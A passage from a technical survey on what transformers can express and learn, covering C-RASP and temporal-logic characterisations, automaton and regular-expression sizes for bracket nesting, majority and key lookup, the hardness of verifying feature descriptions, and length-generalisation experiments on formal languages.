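| Dyck-1, bounded depth of two or more | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-1, unbounded | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-2, bounded depth of two or more | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-2, unbounded | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

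Adding an end marker would move "the last token is b" out of the past-only and C-RASP columns but leave the other entries unchanged.

A program for $a^n b^n c^n$ compares the three counts and then checks the order by counting errors. An error is an a with a b or c somewhere before it, or a b with a c somewhere before it. The program has depth two, like the one for Dyck-1.

For Dyck-2 with bounded depth, a program first computes the current depth as the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. For each level and kind of bracket, it then subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. If `(` opens a level and `]` closes it, the difference for square brackets falls to −1, and the program records an error. Counts nested three deep are enough for any fixed depth limit, although a higher limit requires more counts.

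This method, like every other C-RASP program, fails when the depth has no limit. A program carries forward only the values of its counts from the first $n$ tokens. If it has $m$ counts, each between 0 and $n$, there are at most $(n+1)^m$ combinations. But there are $2^n$ ways to open $n$ brackets of two kinds, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. For large $n$, $2^n$ exceeds $(n+1)^m$, so two different sequences of opening brackets produce identical counts. The program then gives the same answer for both when the same closing brackets follow, even if those brackets correctly close only one of them.

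A TC0 circuit can recognise unbounded Dyck-2 because it can examine all pairs of positions in parallel. An opening bracket and a later closing bracket are partners if the depth just before the opening bracket equals the depth just after the closing bracket, and the depth stays above that value in between. The circuit checks that the two brackets in each pair are of the same type. C-RASP has no operation that compares two arbitrary positions in this way.

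The Chomsky hierarchy ranks these languages by the memory a machine needs to read them from left to right, and this ranking is a poor guide to what transformers can compute. Parity needs only two states but lies outside C-RASP, while majority needs unlimited memory but takes a single attention layer. C-RASP also cannot express unbounded Dyck-2, which is context-free, yet $a^n b^n c^n$ takes only two layers even though it is not context-free. If the C-RASP idealisation is roughly right, a description language limited to regular conditions could not express some features exactly. One based on context-free grammars would provide a stack that the network cannot simulate in general, but still could not express a simple comparison of three counts.

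C-RASP also handles conditions of the form "A and not B" better than context-free grammars do. "And" and "not" are among its basic operations, so using them to combine C-RASP conditions always gives another C-RASP condition. For example, the condition "more round brackets have opened than closed, and the same is not true of square brackets" is not context-free, but C-RASP can express it with two comparisons and no nested counting.

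## How long a regular description would have to be

A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, makes every feature language finite and therefore regular. But people have to write a description down and read it, and for several ordinary conditions even the smallest automaton is far too large for that. In one case, a text of 65 tokens is enough to show this. The results on nesting and counting therefore matter even for texts that fit in the context window.

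### Nesting and counting in a finite window

Take brackets of $k$ kinds that nest at most $D$ deep. An automaton has to remember which brackets are open and in what order, because each possible stack requires a different sequence of closing brackets. There is one empty stack, $k$ stacks of height one, $k^2$ of height two, and so on. The smallest automaton therefore has

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^D = \frac{k^{D+1}-1}{k-1}$$

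states for $k \geq 2$, plus a rejecting state for texts that already contain an error. Without the rejecting state, the numbers are:

| Kinds of bracket | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 3 | 40 | 364 | 88,573 |

A context-free grammar for unlimited depth needs only $k+1$ rules, one for each kind of bracket and one for the empty string. (A common variant adds the rule $S \to SS$, making $k+2$.) So with two kinds of bracket, three rules cover more strings than the 2,047 states do, and with three kinds, four rules cover more than the 88,573 states do.

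Regular expressions have the same problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) defines bounded nesting with one kind of bracket by $D_1 = (ab)^*$ and $D_{m+1} = (a\,D_m\,b)^*$, where *a* opens a bracket and *b* closes it. Each level adds two letters. With two kinds of bracket, each level must contain the level below it twice, so the length roughly doubles with each level and reaches 4,092 brackets at depth ten. No regular expression for this language is much less than half as long, because an expression with $s$ letters converts to a nondeterministic automaton with $s+1$ states, and such an automaton needs a separate state for each of the 2,047 possible stacks of open brackets.

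Most of this length is repetition. A notation with named parts can describe each level in three short rules that refer to the level below, or 30 rules for depth ten. The language is still regular, so the length of a description depends on the notation as well as the class.

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar gap in recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and carry forward a vector of fixed size. A finite automaton needs a separate state for every possible stack of open brackets. With 100,000 kinds of bracket and a depth limit of three, there are about $10^{15}$ possible stacks, far too many for a network with one hidden unit per state. The paper's construction needs only 150 hidden units because it stores the stack itself, as three symbols of 17 bits each.

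Some features need only part of the stack. On correctly nested text, a feature for "some bracket is open" depends only on the depth, so 11 states are enough for depth ten. A feature that fires when the innermost open bracket is square needs at least $2^D$ states for depth $D$, or 1,024 at depth ten, even with only round and square brackets. If two stacks of height $D$ differ, closing the brackets they share at the top leaves a round bracket innermost in one text and a square bracket innermost in the other, so the automaton must have been in different states before those brackets were closed.

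For majority, the number of states grows in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose an automaton has to be right only on texts of up to $n$ letters, all a's or b's. The proof that majority is not regular still applies to the beginnings $a^i$ and $a^j$ with $i < j \le n/2$, so these need different states. Beginnings made of b's need different states for a similar reason. The automaton therefore needs at least $n$ states, and $n+2$ are enough. It tracks the surplus of a's and stops once the remaining letters cannot change the outcome. For a window of 100,000 tokens, a reader would summarise the 100,000 or so states as "one step up for every a, one step down for every b", which describes a counter.

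Joining conditions with "and" can multiply the number of states. Checking for "more a's than b's, and more c's than d's" in the same window requires a different state for each beginning made of up to 25,000 a's followed by up to 25,000 c's, which is more than 625 million states. C-RASP, the language of programs that count earlier positions, expresses the condition with two comparisons.

A description in a counting notation can be longer or shorter than an automaton, depending on the language. An automaton needs only two states to check whether the number of a's is even, however long the text is. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property on texts with at most $2k$ a's by listing the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on, which takes $k+1$ equations. For "more than $k$ a's", an automaton needs $k+2$ states, while C-RASP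 needs a single comparison, and the length of that comparison grows only with the number of digits in $k$.

A result in the same paper partly supports the objection. For texts of up to $n$ tokens, any C-RASP formula can be converted to one that only compares sums of counts with constants, and such formulas define exactly the past-only languages. The new formula's length is polynomial in $n$ and in the length of the original. So a much weaker class is enough in principle for a finite window, but the description may grow polynomially with the window's length.

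### Looking up a key

Automata do worst when a feature has to look something up. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) studies texts that list $L = 2^m$ different keys, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$, and end with a query that repeats one of the keys. The task is to return that key's value. Each key-value pair is a single token, so a text with 64 keys has 65 tokens.

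An automaton must store every value, because the query can be for any of them. With $L$ keys, it therefore needs at least $2^L$ states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 keys.

One softmax attention head can do the task. It represents each key as $m$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and scores a pair by the dot product of its key with the query, multiplied by $\tfrac12\ln(3m)$. A pair's attention weight then falls by a factor of $3m$ for each coordinate in which its key differs from the query. The wrong pairs together receive less than 40% of the right pair's weight, so the weighted average of the values has the correct sign. The vectors need only $m+2$ coordinates.

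C-RASP can express the task, but only with a long program. The known translation from transformers to C-RASP lists every possible query vector, and Altabaa and colleagues prove that an exponential cost is unavoidable. The argument is like the one that rules out unbounded Dyck-2. A program with $s$ counts, each between 0 and $L$, needs a different combination of counts for every one of the $2^L$ assignments of values, because any two assignments differ at some key that the query may repeat:

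$$(L+1)^s \ge 2^L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)} .$$

One count per key is enough, which puts the smallest program in the following ranges.

| Key length $m$ | Keys | Width of the attention head | Counts in the smallest C-RASP program | Automaton states, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 11 to 64 | $2^{64}$ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12 | 103 to 1,024 | $2^{1024}$ |
| 16 | 65,536 | 18 | 4,096 to 65,536 | $2^{65536}$ |

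The length of a C-RASP description with one clause per key is exponential in the length of a key, but at most proportional to the number of keys. It would be tedious to read, though a computer could store and search it. The automaton would be too large to store. A description language with an operation for "the value given with this key" would need one line.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained transformers on the task with $m$ from 2 to 6. Those with softmax attention reached 100% accuracy in every run. Those with uniform attention, which can only average over all earlier positions, fell to about 55% at $m = 6$, even with four layers and a width of 256. Guessing gives 50%. Altabaa and colleagues note that difficulty in training may have contributed to the low accuracy.

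### Counting to doubly exponential numbers

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines how much a transformer, a formula and an automaton for the same language can differ in size, measured by the number of bits it takes to write each one down. The paper constructs a series of languages, numbered by $n$, for which the size of a transformer with unique hard attention grows only polynomially in $n$. The smallest formula in linear temporal logic, the logic with "since", grows exponentially, and the smallest automaton grows doubly exponentially, with at least $2^{2^n}$ states.

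The proof builds a counter out of attention. It starts with texts that count in binary and attach a letter to each number, such as

$$0000\,a\,\#\;0001\,b\,\#\;0010\,a\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,c\,\#.$$

At each #, earlier layers have collected the digits of the number just before it. Attention finds the previous #, and the transformer checks that the new number is one more than the previous number. If each number has $N$ digits, a transformer of size polynomial in $N$ can check the whole text, although every correct text has $2^N$ blocks.

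These numbers can serve as addresses. If the count restarts from zero whenever it reaches its maximum, the text consists of rows of $2^N$ cells, each with an address and a symbol. The cell directly above the current one is the nearest earlier cell with the same address. An attention head can find it by scoring each position by its number of matching digits and breaking ties in favor of the nearest position. The transformer can then compare each row with the previous one, symbol by symbol. This requires attention only to earlier positions, so features of models that generate text can use it.

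A row can hold an exponentially large memory, and successive rows can record the steps of a machine that uses it. The proof uses a machine that counts in binary from zero until all $2^n$ digits are 1. The transformer accepts only a complete and correct record of the run, which has at least $2^{2^n}$ rows, or more than four billion for $n = 5$.

The length of this record determines minimum sizes for the other descriptions. If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because cutting the loops out of a longer path leaves a shorter text that it also accepts. The automaton therefore needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. The shortest text that satisfies a temporal formula is at most exponentially longer than the formula, so the formula's length must be at least exponential in $n$.

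The gap cannot be larger than this. Hard attention copies vectors instead of adding up many of them, so the numbers in the network need at most polynomially many bits. This limits how many different vectors can occur, so the network can be described by one temporal formula for each possible vector at each layer, with at most exponential total length. Converting that description to an automaton adds at most one more exponential. In the other direction, every temporal formula converts to a transformer of polynomial size.

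The theorem alone does not resolve the objection about finite windows, because the texts in the proof are too long for any window. A feature that fires only after four billion rows never fires in practice, so "never fires" is a short regular description of what it does. However, an automaton still needs at least $2^{64}$ states to check that one row of 64 binary symbols repeats the row before it, for the same reason as in key lookup.

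### Checking a description against a feature

A short description is useful only if someone can tell whether it is correct. Two standard questions are emptiness (whether a transformer accepts any text) and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same texts). Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both are EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers. An algorithm can answer them using memory exponential in the transformer's size, and they are as hard as any problem solvable with that much memory. For deterministic finite automata, both questions take polynomial time.

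The difficulty comes from the same rows of addressed cells. They can record a run of any machine with exponential memory, and a small transformer can be built to accept only the records of successful runs. Deciding whether this transformer accepts any text therefore decides whether the machine can succeed. This emptiness problem is a special case of equivalence, since one can compare the transformer with another that accepts nothing. An algorithm matches this lower bound by translating the transformers into exponentially long temporal formulas and testing those, using memory polynomial in the formulas' length.

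Temporal-logic formulas can be converted efficiently to transformers, so checking a temporal-logic description of a feature is an equivalence problem of this kind. Even verifying that a feature never fires can be that hard.

Emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a program can check multiplication by counting, and they use this to build programs whose accepted texts encode whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution. The result holds even for programs of depth two, and so for two-layer transformers that compute the sums inside attention exactly. It also means that no computable function of two differing programs' sizes bounds the length of the shortest text on which they disagree.

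If the transformer also rounds the sums inside attention, the length of the regular description has a limit, which is exponential in the transformer's size. But this idealisation excludes majority and bounded nesting. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that trained transformers can handle such tasks on texts longer than those they trained on, so this more favourable result may not cover the features of interest.

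A finite window makes emptiness decidable, because an algorithm can try every text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that the problem with a length limit is NP-complete for a broad class of transformers, when running time is measured against the limit. A method that is always fast and always right is therefore unlikely to exist.

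In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate C-RASP programs into a language that existing software can check efficiently. They used this to search for smaller programs equivalent to a given one. The checks took about 20 seconds in total for majority and 42 seconds for Dyck-1, but the search did not finish within 300 seconds for several other languages. This makes it feasible to compare two short descriptions, but the method starts from a program of a few lines, whereas a feature comes as a large set of network weights.

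In general, then, researchers have to test a description of a feature on a sample of texts. The hardness results don't rule out methods that prove a description correct for some features and return no answer for others. Without such a proof, a description that matches the feature on the sample may still be wrong on other texts.

### Worst cases and ordinary features

Succinctness and hardness theorems show that some transformers are very hard to describe or check, but not how common such transformers are. The proofs use hand-chosen weights, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training can find such compact solutions. Their construction also needs more layers as $n$ grows, because it collects the digits of each address one at a time, while a feature in a real model has a fixed number of layers below it. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that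 cannot encode large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

The sizes for brackets, majority and key lookup don't depend on special weights, but they are for exact descriptions. A feature may compute the condition only approximately, or only on the texts that usually occur. Hewitt and colleagues cite studies in which clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. An automaton with 40 states plus a rejecting state can track three kinds of bracket to that depth. On text nested no deeper than that, a feature that follows this automaton behaves the same as one that follows an unlimited stack. Researchers can tell the two apart only on texts with deeper nesting, which samples of ordinary writing seldom contain.

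## What small transformers learn when trained on formal languages

Even when a proof shows that some transformer can recognise a language, training may not produce one that does. To test this, researchers generate strings from a language whose class they know and train a small transformer on the short ones. They then test the model on new strings of the same lengths and on longer strings. A model can do well at the trained lengths by using shortcuts that work only there. Good results on much longer strings, known as length generalisation, are better evidence that it has learned the language's rule.

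The training task comes in two forms. In recognition, the model reads a whole string and classifies it as inside or outside the language. This requires examples of strings outside the language, and the choice of those strings affects how hard the task is. In next-symbol prediction, the model is trained only on strings from the language and has to predict, at every position, the set of symbols that could come next. For nested brackets, this includes predicting which closing bracket could come next, if any, and whether the string could end there. This form is closer to language modelling, which also involves a prediction at every token.

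In an early study from 2020, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal trained transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on a set of regular languages. The LSTMs did well on all of them, while the transformers failed on some that looked very simple. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which kinds of network generalise to longer strings. Later studies replaced that hierarchy with language classes derived from transformers.

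### C-RASP as a predictor

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that transformers generalise to longer strings when a C-RASP program can solve the task. Their programs can also check a position's remainder after division by a fixed number and look back a fixed distance.

They first proved a theorem about an idealised learner. The learner is given the correct output for every string up to length $n/2$ and, among the transformers with context window $n$ that fit all of them, chooses one that is close to the simplest. Simplicity combines the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention that depends on position alone. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then for all large enough $n$ the learner's choice is also correct on strings up to length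 $n$. The program's existence limits how complex the choices can become as $n$ grows, so they implement only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, and the learner rules it out once the training data includes strings of that length. The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be, and real training neither covers every string nor selects for the simplest solution.

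Huang and colleagues trained models, with learned positional encodings or with none, on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51–100 and 101–150. A string counted as correct only if the model predicted the right set of next symbols at every position. The team tried hyperparameters in order of increasing complexity until a setting worked well up to length 100, so only the strings of length 101–150 tested generalization.

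The languages included the 17 regular ones from the 2020 benchmark. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. Models with positional encodings generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four. Models without positional encodings also generalised on the languages whose programs needed no positional information.

Older measures of complexity predicted these results less well. Models failed on the star-free condition "the last symbol other than 2 is a 0", yet those with positional encodings learned the set of even-length strings over the single letter a, which is not star-free. Dot-depth, which measures how often a star-free expression has to alternate between concatenation and Boolean operations, didn't rank the languages correctly either. Models succeeded on brackets nested up to twelve deep (dot-depth 12) but failed on the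 last-symbol condition (dot-depth 2). The transformers also generalised on majority, which is outside the circuit class AC0, but not on binary addition, which is in it.

Results on copying are relevant to features for distant dependence. Models generalised when copying strings in which no symbol occurred twice, but failed on random sequences of two symbols. If every symbol is unique, the model can find its place by searching the string for the symbol it has just written. With repeated symbols, that search finds many places, so the model would need another way to track its position.

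### Twelve languages and a stricter test

Li and Cotterell tested their theory, in which transformers without positional encodings are as expressive as past-only temporal logic. They trained five-layer models of width 64 to recognize whether a string belonged to a language, using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. For many languages, the wrong strings differed only slightly from correct ones, such as a correctly nested string with one bracket flipped. They trained 15 models per language, using five random seeds at each of three learning rates, and counted the language as learned if at least one model reached 100% accuracy.

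The transformers reached 100% on all of the suite's five languages inside the past-only class and on none of its seven outside it. The table shows nine of the twelve languages.

| Condition | In the past-only class | Accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| First letter is b | yes | 100% |
| Contains an a | yes | 100% |
| Contains an a and, anywhere later, a b | yes | 100% |
| Last letter is b | no | 64.8% |
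| Contains an a directly followed by a b | no | 62.1% |
| $(ab)^*$, brackets of depth one | no | 87.7% |
| Brackets of depth up to two | no | 83.4% |
| $a^n b^n$ | no | 83.3% |
| Even number of b's | no | 52.1% |

An LSTM trained on the same data reached 100% on all twelve languages in its best run, so the data contained enough information to learn them. Learning was not always reliable even inside the class, since accuracy for "contains an a" averaged 88.8% over the 15 runs.

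The failure on "last letter is b" occurs because Li and Cotterell read the answer at the end marker, so it does not apply to a feature at the letter itself.

The proofs for the other conditions rely on attention weights rounding to zero. This did not happen in the experiments, because the models used 32-bit numbers and the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position, so rounding cannot have caused the models' failures. Li and Cotterell still take the failures as strong support for their theory, since the models did no better than it predicts even in this favourable setting.

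### Why bounded nesting passes one test and fails another

The two studies seem to contradict each other on bounded nesting. C-RASP can express it but past-only logic cannot, and the models in each study behaved as that study's theory predicted. Both test suites include the language $(ab)^*$, written with different letters. A third study, by Altabaa and colleagues, also includes bounded nesting.

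| | Huang and colleagues | Li and Cotterell | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest training string | 50 symbols | 40 symbols | 64 brackets |
| Longest test string | 150 symbols | 500 symbols | 512 brackets |
| Task | next symbols | recognition | next symbols |
| Strings with errors | no | yes, one bracket flipped | no |
| Positional encodings | learned, or none | none | nine options |
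| Maximum depth | 2, 3, 4 and 12 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 8 |
| Longer strings | generalised | failed | failed at depth 4 |

The form of the task accounts for part of the difference. In a string from $(ab)^*$, every a must be followed by b, and after a b the string can continue with a or end. A model that predicts the next symbol therefore needs only the current letter. For deeper nesting, it needs the current depth, which is the difference between two counts. A model trained on recognition generally also has to track whether an error occurred earlier.

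String length accounts for more. Flipping one bracket in a balanced string makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, so a model could reject all of Li and Cotterell's wrong strings by comparing the two counts. But attention computes averages, so a difference of two shrinks as the string gets longer, from $2/40 = 0.05$ at 40 symbols to $0.004$ at 500. A model that rejects strings whose average imbalance exceeds 0.02 would be right on every training string but would accept wrong strings of more than 100 symbols. No training string requires a lower cut-off. The same applies to $a^n b^n$, where the wrong strings lack a single letter. Li and Cotterell suggest that their longer test strings may explain why earlier work reported success on the similar language $a^n b^n c^n$.

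Detecting whether an *a* has occurred does not have this problem. An attention head can score each *a* much higher than other letters, so that even one *a* receives most of the attention. If its score is higher by 10, a single *a* among 500 letters gets about 98% of the attention.

On this reading, small transformers learn to track bounded nesting, but the rule they learn is accurate only up to some multiple of the training length. It held at three times that length for Huang and colleagues and failed over longer ranges in the other two studies. This explanation is an inference from the studies' set-ups, because none of the three varied these factors one at a time. It is consistent with the results of Altabaa and colleagues, who trained and tested models on strings of the same length. Their models solved brackets of depth up to four at every length tested, up to 512 brackets.

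### Seven theories and three experiments

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on the same tasks. Four are classes of languages: star-free, AC0, TC0 and C-RASP. MPC treats tokens as machines that exchange limited messages in a fixed number of rounds, with unlimited computation between rounds. BAPO limits how much information about the first part of a text can reach the second part. Sensitivity is a theory of what transformers can learn, based on how often changing one input bit changes the answer.

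For each of 19 tasks, the team worked out whether each theory predicts "easy" or "hard", proving new results where the literature had none. The tasks included majority, parity, nested brackets, looking up a symbol by position, binary addition and finding paths in graphs. For brackets and addition, the team scored models by the share of fully correct answers. On the other tasks, it rescaled accuracy so that the best constant guess scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, which made the tasks comparable. A score of 0.9 counted as solving a task.

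The experiments asked three things:

- **Same length.** Can a transformer with four layers and a width of 256 learn the task at a given size? The team trained a separate model for each size from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples and five random seeds. A task was easy if any run solved it at size 256.
- **Longer inputs.** Does a model trained on sizes 8 to 32 also work at sizes up to 256? The team tried three model sizes and nine positional encodings, which makes 27 configurations, again with five seeds each. A task was easy if a single trained model solved it at every tested size.
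- **Pretrained models.** Can large language models do the task from a description and three solved examples?

The table shows how many of each theory's predictions matched the outcomes. The last row gives the score for predicting "hard" on every task.

| | Same length (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
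| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Among the theories that cover every task, C-RASP best predicts which tasks transformers learn. It beats star-free by only one task when test inputs are as long as the training inputs. The gap is larger on longer inputs, where star-free does no better than always predicting "hard". TC0 and MPC do worse than always predicting "hard" in all three experiments. TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so it rules tasks out but gives no reason to expect training to succeed on the rest.

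### Majority, brackets and lookup

The tasks closest to counting, nesting and distant dependence gave the following results.

| Task | Star-free predicts | C-RASP predicts | Same length | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | hard | easy | solved | solved |
| Parity | hard | hard | failed | failed |
| One kind of bracket, depth up to 4 | easy | easy | solved | failed |
| One kind of bracket, any depth | hard | easy | failed | solved |
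| Two kinds of bracket, depth up to 4 | easy | easy | solved | failed |
| Two kinds of bracket, any depth | hard | hard | failed | failed |
| One-hop lookup | easy | hard | solved | solved |
| Two-hop lookup | easy | hard | failed | failed |
| Three-hop lookup | easy | hard | failed | failed |

Majority is the clearest case against a purely regular account. Transformers of every size learned it and generalised to strings eight times longer than those in training, although no finite automaton can recognise it for strings of every length.

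Two experiments tested different models on one kind of bracket with unlimited depth. The first used only rotary positional encodings (RoPE), and its models solved the task up to 64 pairs of brackets but failed at the trained length. The second tried all 27 configurations with five seeds each, and one run out of 135 generalised to longer strings, reaching 256 pairs. That run used a medium-sized model with a start token and no positional encoding. Training can therefore find a rule that works over this range, as C-RASP allows, but it rarely does.

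Unlimited depth also requires fewer distinctions than limited depth in this test. With one kind of bracket and no limit, an opening bracket can always come next, so the model only has to detect whether the depth is zero. With a limit of four, it must also detect when the depth has reached four, which means comparing the count with a second constant. This may be why the limited version failed on longer strings.

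In one-hop lookup, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. For example, the answer after `c a d b c` is `a`. Two-hop lookup repeats this step from the position the first step reached. Models learned one hop at every size, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to longer strings. They learned two hops only at size 8 and never learned three hops.

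Altabaa and colleagues treat one-hop lookup as evidence against C-RASP, which cannot express it because counts do not record which symbol came last. The strings they used weaken this evidence. Each symbol was chosen at random from the three that differ from the one before, so the previous occurrence of a symbol was on average only four positions back, and it was more than 20 back in about one string in 2,200. Longer strings therefore did not require longer lookups, and a C-RASP program that can read symbols at fixed distances could give the right answer on almost all of them. The short distances also remove the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose models failed on "the last symbol other than 2 is a 0", where any number of 2's can follow the 0.

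Lookup by position is better evidence. The input is a list of symbols followed by a position number, and the model has to output the symbol at that position. Models learned this at all sizes up to 256, with every position equally likely. C-RASP predicts that the task is hard when the list can grow without limit. As with key lookup, a program exists for any fixed length, but the program grows with the length, so C-RASP is a poor guide to the size of the solution.

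Models trained with uniform attention, the only kind that C-RASP describes, did much worse than ordinary models on many of the tasks.

### The effect of positional encodings

Positional encodings affect both what a transformer can express and which rule it learns in training. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, no single encoding worked for every task. On the task with one kind of bracket and unlimited nesting depth, the only success came without any encoding. One-hop lookup generalised with relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens. Lookup by position generalised with sinusoidal encodings, in a version of the task limited to queries about the first 20 positions.

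An encoding that helps with one condition can therefore interfere with another. A token's position is irrelevant to bracket counting, and a model that has learned to use it on short strings may make errors at positions it has never seen. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each training string at a random position, so that training covered all the encodings the test strings would use.

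Some conditions need positional information. Li and Cotterell's models, which had none, reached only 62.1% on "contains an a directly followed by a b". Huang and colleagues' models with learned encodings generalised on a similar condition, "never three 0's in a row". A feature that detects a fixed phrase is thus easy to learn for a model with positional encodings, although the idealised models without them cannot express it.

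The attention mask also affects accuracy. Li and Cotterell trained transformers to recognize strings that begin with two b's, using either a strict mask, which prevents a token from attending to itself, or the ordinary mask, which allows it. The best run reached 100% accuracy with the strict mask and 95.8% with the ordinary one, and the average fell from 96.3% to 74.4%. Under the ordinary mask, the first b averages over one b and the second over two identical b's, which gives the same result, so the model cannot tell the two positions apart. A start token or a positional encoding would remove this problem.

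### Parity: expressible but not learned

A failed experiment can mean that no transformer of that kind can express the rule, or that training did not find it. The second explanation fits parity better. Altabaa and colleagues trained models on 8-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, and a model saw each about 2,000 times during training. With the largest training set, its accuracy on the training examples was only between 49.7% and 59.1%. C-RASP excludes parity because no program computes it at all lengths, but this does not explain why a model could not learn it for 256 strings of the same length.

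Hahn and Rofin proposed an explanation in 2024. The average sensitivity of a function is the expected number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\right],$$

where $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. For parity every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. For majority a flip matters only when the vote is almost tied, so the average grows like $\sqrt{n}$. With 101 bits, it is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. If a function depends on only $k$ of the bits, its average sensitivity is at most $k$.

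Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must also be sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weights that compute such a function are therefore isolated points of low training loss. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and is unlikely to find one.

Other results partly support this account. Parity over two or three fixed positions has low sensitivity, and Altabaa and colleagues found that models could learn it at every size, though at most one run in 25 succeeded at size 64 and above. When the input specified the two or three positions, the models failed, even though the function still depended on few of the bits. Low sensitivity is therefore not enough to make a task learnable. The theory also covers only functions of random bits, not nested brackets.

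Zetzsche and colleagues study how many examples a learner needs to identify a language. Experiments show that transformers fail to generalise on parity when a string may contain at most $k$ a's, even for $k = 50$. C-RASP can express this bounded version of parity, so the theory predicts that they will generalise. The size of the C-RASP formula may explain the failure. For formulas that use only positive counts, Zetzsche and colleagues prove that a number of examples exponential in the formula's size is always enough to identify the right language. With the formula lengths given earlier, this bound is exponential in $k$ for parity but only polynomial in $k$ for "more than $k$ a's". In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on conditions of this second kind. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that parity needs that many examples.

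A rule may also be easier to learn if a short program can express it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that draws random weights until it finds some that fit all the training examples. If a small transformer can run a C-RASP program for the task, many settings of a larger transformer's weights contain a copy of it. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the larger network's depth times its width. A general argument that only counts the weights would give depth times the square of the width. The result applies to nesting with one kind of bracket, but only for new strings from the same distribution as the training data, and real networks aren't trained by drawing random weights until some fit.

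Whether a small transformer learns a rule can depend as much on the training signal as on the rule itself. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to tell whether a list of connections in a graph contains a given one, and the models failed when trained only on the final answer. The researchers then put the question before the list and also trained the model to say, after each connection, whether it was the one in question. Models then solved the task at almost every size, and one configuration generalised to graphs eight times larger than those in training. A language model gets a training signal at every token, so tasks that small models fail to learn from a single answer may be easier for it to learn than those failures suggest.

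### Pretrained models

Altabaa and colleagues tested the pretrained models GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are older than the leading models of December 2026. They switched off the models' reasoning because the theories describe a single pass through the network. Without reasoning, the models solved only two of the 17 tasks at the largest size: checking whether all bits are 1 or any bit is 1, and finding a connection in a list. They failed on majority with 128 bits, which a small transformer learns easily. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to that size, but not brackets or binary addition.

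These results provide little evidence about the models' features. In the bracket task, a model had to list every possible next symbol after each prefix of the string, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Altabaa and colleagues think this format probably caused GPT-5's failures on the task when it used reasoning. A model could track nesting depth while writing code and still fail such a test.

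### From behaviour to features

If a small transformer gives the right answer on every test string, its last layer must contain at least one feature that distinguishes strings requiring different answers. In next-symbol prediction, the model's score for "the string can end here" is a linear function of its last activation vector, so the score is such a feature. For a model trained on Dyck-1, this score is above its threshold on the test strings exactly when no bracket is open, so the feature language agrees with Dyck-1 on those strings. The test cannot show whether the two also agree on longer strings.

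Correct answers do not show how the model represents depth in earlier layers. The activation along one direction might grow with depth, or each depth might have its own direction. The model could also represent the shares of opening and closing brackets separately until the last layer compares them. All three would produce the same output, but a sparse autoencoder would have different features to find in each case, and each would need a different description.

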